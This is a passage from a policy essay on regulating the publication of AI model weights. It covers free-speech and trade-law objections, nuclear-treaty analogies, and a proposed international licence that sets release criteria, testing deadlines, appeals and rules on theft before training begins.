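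Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A restriction might violate the rights of people who need the weights to use a model, although most users can rely on hosted access. Publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation would also be expressive. Even then, he thinks, the government would win if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the restriction went no further than necessary. The four designs differ on this last condition. If testing a model would protect the public equally well, a blanket commitment to withhold weights goes further than necessary.

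Lawyers also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told NTIA that the government might have to tailor any policy on open models to the First Amendment, and the Abundance Institute made a similar argument. An essay in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply their strictest test, which few restrictions survive. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a group of lawyers who disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 agreed that the free-speech case against it was "quite weak".

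The courts haven't settled whether model weights are protected expression, and none of the cases in this line concerned weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) still treated the question as open in April 2026. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) said on 28 October that the answer remained unclear, and that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless.

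The best-known protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The owner of a Baltimore cinema had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, that the censor must prove the film is unprotected, and that the court must decide promptly. The appeals panel in Bernstein's case applied similar standards and found that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and set no firm deadline.

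A deferred decision could meet these standards if the authority had to finish its tests by a set date, take any refusal to a judge and prove the danger there. A commitment to withhold would do badly on all three points, since it has no end date, involves no court and leaves the developer to persuade the authority to reopen the question. But the standards might not apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system doesn't have to meet them, and a rule about dangerous capabilities might count as content-neutral.

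A developer that signs a commitment to withhold weights has also consented to the restriction. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to let the agency review anything he wrote about his work before he published it. But he agreed in return for access to government secrets, while a developer would give up publication in return for permission to train a model with its own money. Courts limit how far the government can make people give up a constitutional right to obtain a benefit. If courts treated weights as speech, whether the developer's consent made the commitment enforceable would be one of the hardest questions.

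Closed developers can make free-speech claims too. In *The online 'safety' trap* (The Eternally Radical Idea), Greg Lukianoff, head of the free-speech organisation FIRE, objects to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. He calls AI models expressive tools and says that, without a published threat or legal basis, the order looks like an arbitrary infringement of the rights of Anthropic and its users. The order concerned hosted models, so his objection doesn't depend on openness.

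### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules forbid a member from favouring one foreign country over another and, with many qualifications, from favouring its own products and services over foreign ones. Because these rules concern where a product comes from, treating open and closed models differently would raise an issue under them only if most of the open models came from abroad.

If the United States banned companies from offering open-weight models above some level of ability, most of the models affected might be Chinese, while equally capable American ones could still be sold as hosted services. China could argue that the rule was neutral in wording but protected American companies.

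The closest precedent is a WTO case about cigarettes. A 2009 US law banned flavoured cigarettes, including clove ones, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol, which American companies made. Indonesia complained, and in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States because the reason for the ban, that flavours attract young smokers, applied equally to menthol. By the same reasoning, the United States would have to show that published weights are riskier than a comparable hosted model. It could point to the loss of control after publication, which would give it a stronger defence than it had for menthol.

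Even a strong complaint would face obstacles. The cigarette ruling rested on an agreement about goods, and a model that someone downloads might count as a service, for which each country has made different promises. Members can also invoke an exception for essential security interests. The bans on particular Chinese models that the White House reportedly favoured in July would openly discriminate by origin, so they would depend on this exception.

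Only governments can bring WTO cases, so Meta couldn't use these rules against the United States. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. No WTO panel appears to have heard a case about model weights. Brookings makes an economic argument, not a legal one, when it warns that bans on Chinese models would invite retaliation and compares them to the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

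### A treaty right "without discrimination"

Governments could make a similar claim on behalf of their countries, borrowing wording from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV of the treaty, in force since 1970, recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". A country with no leading AI laboratory could demand an equivalent right to AI, and argue that an agreement to keep weights private would reserve the technology for the few countries that already have it.

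Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers only nuclear energy, so it gives nobody a right to model weights. Its promise of a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" also settles little about what counts as discriminatory. Members must exercise that right in conformity with the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, which applies to all of them except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. India has never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory.

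The longest dispute is about enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in power stations and, taken further, in bombs. Iran maintains that Article IV gives it a right to enrich uranium. The United States has denied that the article, which doesn't mention enrichment, gives any state that right. States that oppose the spread of enrichment plants have offered supplies of fuel instead, including a reserve in Kazakhstan that the International Atomic Energy Agency owns.

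Hosted access resembles the supply of fuel, since a country can use the model but cannot produce or alter it. After the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a government offered hosted access instead of weights would have good reason to ask who could cut it off.

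## An international licence and the point at which release is decided

An agreement that offered countries hosted access instead of weights would need an institution to decide which models to treat that way. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several, usually modelled on the bodies that oversee nuclear energy, aviation or shipping. Most of these researchers want one check before training and another before deployment, but few explain where publishing the weights would fit.

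### What the proposals settle, and when

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would run its own licensing system, and the organisation would check that system against a common minimum standard. The United Nations' civil aviation body already audits governments' oversight of airlines in this way. Countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips.

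A developer would need a licence for any model above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and it would cover Domyn's EUROPA even on the low estimate of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training, the developer would tell its national regulator about its methods, data and computers. Large data centres would need licences too, and couldn't sell computing power to an unlicensed company or project.

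Their sketch of these licences contains no separate rule for publishing weights. Regulators would control access to the deployed model and require measures against unauthorised copying or export of its weights, and a company would have to follow "guidance on model sharing" to get its own licence. A regulator could use those powers to forbid publication, or could authorise it and so make the copying lawful. Whoever wrote the guidance would decide whether weights could be published, and could decide this before or after training.

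Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more definite about timing. He suggests that governments first require notice of large training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually their own approval, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. After training, regulators would use independent evaluations to decide whether to authorise deployment, a step he calls a release gate. If the results weren't good enough, they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. An International AI Agency would set standards for these national systems and monitor them.

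Belfield doesn't say whether the release gate would cover publishing weights. He expects the largest runs to cost too much for open-source groups, which may explain the omission, but Meta and Moonshot have large budgets and publish weights. For the longer term he imagines the United States and its allies training the largest models together. Users would access a model through a hosted service, or licensed organisations in member countries would receive the weights and offer access to others, under monitoring to stop them from passing the weights on. He compares this with shipping enriched uranium to power stations. Nobody else could download the model, so the plan amounts to a commitment to withhold the weights.

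Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat training a model, releasing its weights and providing access through an API as separate activities for which a government could require approval. In their scheme, the developer argues before development starts that release will be safe, and the model is released only when the government can assure the public that it is safe. They draw on Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts aircraft certification to AI and requires approval before large-scale training and again before deployment.

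Özcan and colleagues would decide how widely to release a model after it has been evaluated. A model that is too risky for general publication might still go to credentialed researchers, who already apply for access to genetic databases in a similar way. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't reveal the weights. If no form of release is safe, the model stays private. They want common standards but don't propose a licensing body. Government AI safety institutes would develop the standards first because formal international standards take too long.

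Two other proposals would stop the largest training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, published a draft agreement in 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training. The campaign group ControlAI proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that countries prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. Under these proposals, the question of whether to publish a model would remain only for models below the limit and for those that already exist.

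### One licence, from application to release

None of these proposals describes a release decision in enough detail to apply it. Suppose an agreement covers runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer that hopes to publish the weights applies to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. Under a conditional commitment, the licence could work as follows.

The application includes a **release plan**, which states whether the developer wants to publish the model, which versions, and on what terms. The plan doesn't oblige the developer to publish. A developer that declares its model closed and changes its mind after training has to show that it made the same preparations as everyone else. Without that rule, developers could skip the preparations by calling every model closed at first.

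The authority then sets the **required preparation**, meaning the filtering or removable modules, small-scale trials and limits on intermediate copies discussed earlier.

Before training starts, the authority writes the criteria into the licence. The criteria cover the dangerous tasks, the computing budget and tools that testers will assume an attacker has, the highest score that the retrained model may reach, and the consequence of each result. For instance, a model that scores below the lower limit goes to everyone, one between the two limits goes to vetted researchers, and one above the higher limit stays on the developer's servers. The developer knows the method and the limits but not the test questions, so it can't train the model to pass them.

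Secure storage begins with the first intermediate copy, since a thief could finish training it. When the model is complete, the developer sends the authority a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The authority can later use it to confirm that the developer publishes the same model that the testers examined, a check that outsiders did not have for gpt-oss.

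Post-training ends on day 150, and an outside body has until day 210 to test the model. During that time the developer may offer it as a hosted service if it meets the rules for hosting. Trager and colleagues worry that international inspectors would learn trade secrets, such as training methods, and carry them abroad. They would therefore have national regulators oversee their own countries' most advanced companies under the international standard, and have the organisation's staff monitor companies in countries that ask for it.

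The authority issues a dated decision with reasons on day 210. It publishes the scores and limits but puts anything that would help an attacker in a confidential annex. Özcan and colleagues suggest a similar role for safety institutes, which could work with intelligence agencies and turn secret findings into guidance that other countries can use.

The developer and other member states then have 30 days to appeal. A panel reviews whether the testers applied the criteria correctly, but not the criteria themselves. The weights stay private during an appeal, even if the authority approved publication, because a successful appeal would be useless after people had downloaded them.

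If the model passes, the developer may publish the exact file that the testers examined. If it fails, the refusal states what would justify a new application, such as retraining or the release of a comparable model elsewhere.

Testing and appeal take 90 days in total, well within the eight months that the earlier worked example allowed at a 20 percent risk.

### The same licence under each design

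The steps stay the same under the other designs, but some of them lose their purpose or gain a different one.

| Step | Commitment to withhold | Commitment to publish | Deferred decision | Conditional commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release plan | Hosted access only | Weights by a promised date | The developer's preference | The developer's preference |
| Preparation | Mainly security | Filtering, as the last chance to reduce the danger | Filtering, with no promise that it will be enough | Filtering, aimed at known limits |
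| Criteria | Grounds for lifting the ban, if any | Grounds for an exception, if any | A general duty to prevent harm | Fixed limits |
| Storage | For as long as the model is dangerous | Until publication | Until the decision, or longer after a refusal | Until the decision, or longer after a refusal |
| Outside tests | Needed only for hosted use | Can improve safeguards but not stop publication | Evidence for the authority to weigh | A measurement against the limits |
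| Appeal | Against the terms of the licence | Against the terms of the licence | Against unreasonable judgement | Against errors in testing |

American nuclear regulation, one of the models Mark and Scher discuss, has used both designs in which final approval comes after the product is finished. Under the older procedure, a company got a permit to build a reactor and later needed a separate licence to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and county officials thought residents couldn't evacuate safely and so refused to take part in emergency planning. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a combined licence, which is issued before construction and lists the tests the finished plant must pass. It granted such licences for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in 2012, and confirmed in August 2022 that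 the first had met the criteria in its licence.

Vogtle shows that an authority can hold to criteria for ten years, although the commission approved many changes in that time. Criteria are easier to write for a reactor, however, because engineers know what a finished reactor should do, whereas an AI developer may discover an ability that no one thought to test for.

### Thefts, sales and changes of government

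Withholding a model is often still worthwhile after its weights are stolen. A state agency that steals them will probably keep them to itself, while publishing them would give everyone else the same model. The licence should therefore say that theft doesn't end a developer's commitment to withhold. Otherwise, a developer that regretted its promise could arrange a leak and argue that there was nothing left to protect. The authority would reconsider the commitment only if the model was circulating publicly, which the fingerprint can show as long as nobody has altered the file.

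Preventing theft is harder than writing this rule. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. The fourth and fifth are meant for attacks by states. He thinks companies won't reach them without government help and a requirement that also binds their competitors, because staff would have to accept intrusive vetting and give up ordinary office software. An authority that approves a dangerous model on the promise that it will stay secret should demand this security before training.

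The promise must also hold after a sale or bankruptcy, when the weights may be the company's most valuable asset. The licence can bind any buyer and require the authority's consent to a transfer.

A change of government is a harder problem, because the new government can repeal the law behind the commitment. Dividing control is a partial answer. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. An authority could protect stored weights in a similar way, by encrypting them with a key split between itself, the developer and an international agency. This works for a model that nobody is using, but a model that serves customers has to be decrypted on the machines that run it, and a government could seize those machines.

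The agreement can slow a government that wants to leave it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement could require a year's notice and keep models trained under it subject to its rules after a state leaves, as some nuclear safeguards agreements do for material supplied under them. Other members could also stop selling chips to that state. A government prepared to accept these consequences could still publish the weights in an afternoon, so an authority has good reason to refuse training when the model would be disastrous in the wrong hands.

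### Criteria that go out of date

In the example, 210 days pass between the start of training and the decision. In that time a rival may publish a better model, or researchers may find a cheaper way to remove safeguards. If the authority rewrote the criteria in response, the developer would lose the certainty it relied on when it paid for the run.

The licence can avoid some of this by fixing the method in advance and applying it to the facts at the time of the decision. If the rule is that a model may add no more than 5 percent to what the best public model can do on a dangerous task, testers can make the comparison on the day of the decision. The developer knows the rule in advance and can follow its rivals' releases as well as the authority can. The licence can also require testers to use the best attack techniques published up to the day testing starts.

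A limit that rises as public models become more dangerous needs a fixed ceiling above it. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5 percent more dangerous than the last, the tenth is 63 percent more dangerous than the starting point, although every release met the rule. The authority should base the ceiling on the harm it wants to prevent, and not raise it because other models have come close.

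That leaves dangers that nobody foresaw. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a scientific board that assesses whether new chemistry affects its treaty, and Özcan and colleagues suggest similar bodies for AI. Such a board could add a criterion during a training run, but only for a new kind of danger and with published evidence. The developer should then get extra time to adapt the model, and an early warning if an intermediate copy already shows the problem. The developer would still face some uncertainty, but much less than if officials could refuse publication for any reason.

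### An authority that never decides

Delay can have the same effect as refusal without anyone having to defend a decision to refuse. Mark and Scher consider slow administrative procedure the largest legal obstacle to approving AI models, because agencies work more slowly than developers. In influenza research, for instance, a late US policy left projects on hold for more than a year.

If the authority has a deadline, there must be a rule for what happens when it misses it. Automatic approval would allow the release of untested models, as with the scheduled American releases discussed earlier, and would reward a developer for obstructing the tests. Automatic refusal would give the authority little reason to hurry. American drug regulation takes a middle course. Companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which accepts target dates in return, but a drug can't be sold just because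 the agency misses its date.

An AI authority could go further without making release automatic. If it missed the deadline, the file would go to a second testing body named in the licence, at the authority's expense. If that body also failed to report within, say, 30 days, a court or panel could order a decision. The developer could keep selling hosted access throughout, which would limit its losses. Only one extension should be allowed, for a stated reason such as a test result that needs checking.

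Mark and Scher advise regulators to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Under this licence, once the developer hands over the finished model, it would be entitled to a decision by a set date, though not necessarily a favourable one. Under a commitment to withhold the weights, the licence could at least set dates on which the authority must review the ban.

### Members that refuse, and countries outside

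Governments disagree about openness, and some would not sign an agreement that forces their companies to keep large models private. Özcan and colleagues note that 64 signatories, not including the United States or the United Kingdom, endorsed open-source AI for the public at the Paris summit in February 2025. The agreement could require the same tests everywhere but let each member choose between a commitment to withhold and a conditional commitment. A member that dislikes blanket bans could approve the release of any model that meets the common criteria.

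An international licensing agreement couldn't let members set their own criteria, because weights published in one country are available in every country. Developers would apply to the most lenient member, and that member would decide for everyone. Export control regimes deal with a similar problem through a rule against undercutting, under which members tell each other about sales they have refused so that a buyer can't try the next country. In a licensing agreement, a member would have to consult the others before approving a model that one of them had turned down.

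Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country could be certified only if its own law restricted trade with uncertified countries. Punishing a member that broke the rules would then be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. The weakness is that if one important market left, others could follow in turn.

Countries outside the agreement are a larger gap. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, because of export controls, espionage and general hostility. But such an agency would leave out Chinese developers, the most popular publishers of open weights. Trade rules would constrain them only partly, because a ban on importing products made with uncertified AI can stop a company from selling those products but can't stop a criminal from downloading the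 weights.

Belfield would rely mainly on controlling the supply of chips, which come from a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries. He would deny the most advanced chips to countries without certified regulation, and expects this to work because chips become outdated too quickly for countries to stockpile them. This slows the development of the next model but does nothing about one that is already public. It also gives the excluded country a reason to build its own chip industry, although Belfield thinks that would take years at least.

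When an outsider publishes a dangerous model, members can only adjust. Comparing new models with the best public one adjusts the release standard automatically, and the fixed ceiling stops members from citing the outsider's model to justify releasing a more dangerous one. Members can also spend more on defence. Özcan and colleagues recommend teams that watch for attacks using AI, and tighter controls on laboratory equipment and ingredients. These measures work whatever model the attacker has.

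Giving the outsider a reason to join would be better, and an agreement about release might be easier for China than one about training. China's draft export rules already treat publishing weights as an export that needs at least an automatic licence. If the rules take effect, China will have an office that handles licence applications, and that office could apply an agreed safety test without licensing training.

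### Who pays for a mistake

An authority can err by keeping a safe model private or by allowing the release of a dangerous one, and each error harms different people. The timing of the decision determines which error is more likely and how much warning people get.

| Design | Likelier mistake | Developer | States that would have used the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to withhold | A safe model stays private | Loses income, but knew before it invested | Depend on hosted access or go without | Pays more for services and loses some defensive tools |
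| Commitment to publish | A dangerous model goes out | Loses reputation and may face lawsuits | Get the model, and suffer the misuse with everyone else | Bears most of the harm |
| Deferred decision | Either, depending on pressure and delay | Can lose much of its investment without warning | Can't plan until the decision | Bears the harm if officials give way |
| Conditional commitment | A danger that the criteria omit, or a safe model that narrowly fails | Can lose income, but knew the limits | Can prepare for either result | Bears the harm of whatever the criteria omit |

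The harm from a published model can fall on people whose governments had no part in the decision. Suppose publishing a model would bring a benefit of 6 to its home country and 4 to the rest of the world, and would do expected harm of 20, spread evenly over the world's population. If the home country has 5 percent of that population, its share of the harm is 1, so its regulator sees a net gain of 5 and approves, although the world as a whole loses 10. A regulator may also refuse a model that would benefit the world if open weights would compete with the hosted services that its country's companies sell.

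This is the main weakness of leaving the decision to national regulators, as Trager and colleagues do to protect trade secrets. Common criteria and other members' right to appeal both reduce it. Countries without leading laboratories need these safeguards most, since they can neither test such models themselves nor build a replacement if they are refused one. Trager and colleagues want countries with and without leading laboratories on the organisation's board, and suggest reserving places for the most advanced, as the nuclear agency does.

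Money can repair some of these mistakes. A developer refused permission to release its model can still sell access to it, and the agreement could oblige the developer to serve every member on equal terms, with hosts in more than one country so that no one government could cut off the others. Trager and colleagues would add liability rules to deter developers from causing harm, but victims would struggle to prove which of several public models an attacker had used. A developer can also pay damages only up to what it owns, so under any design the public would bear the remaining cost of a large enough disaster.
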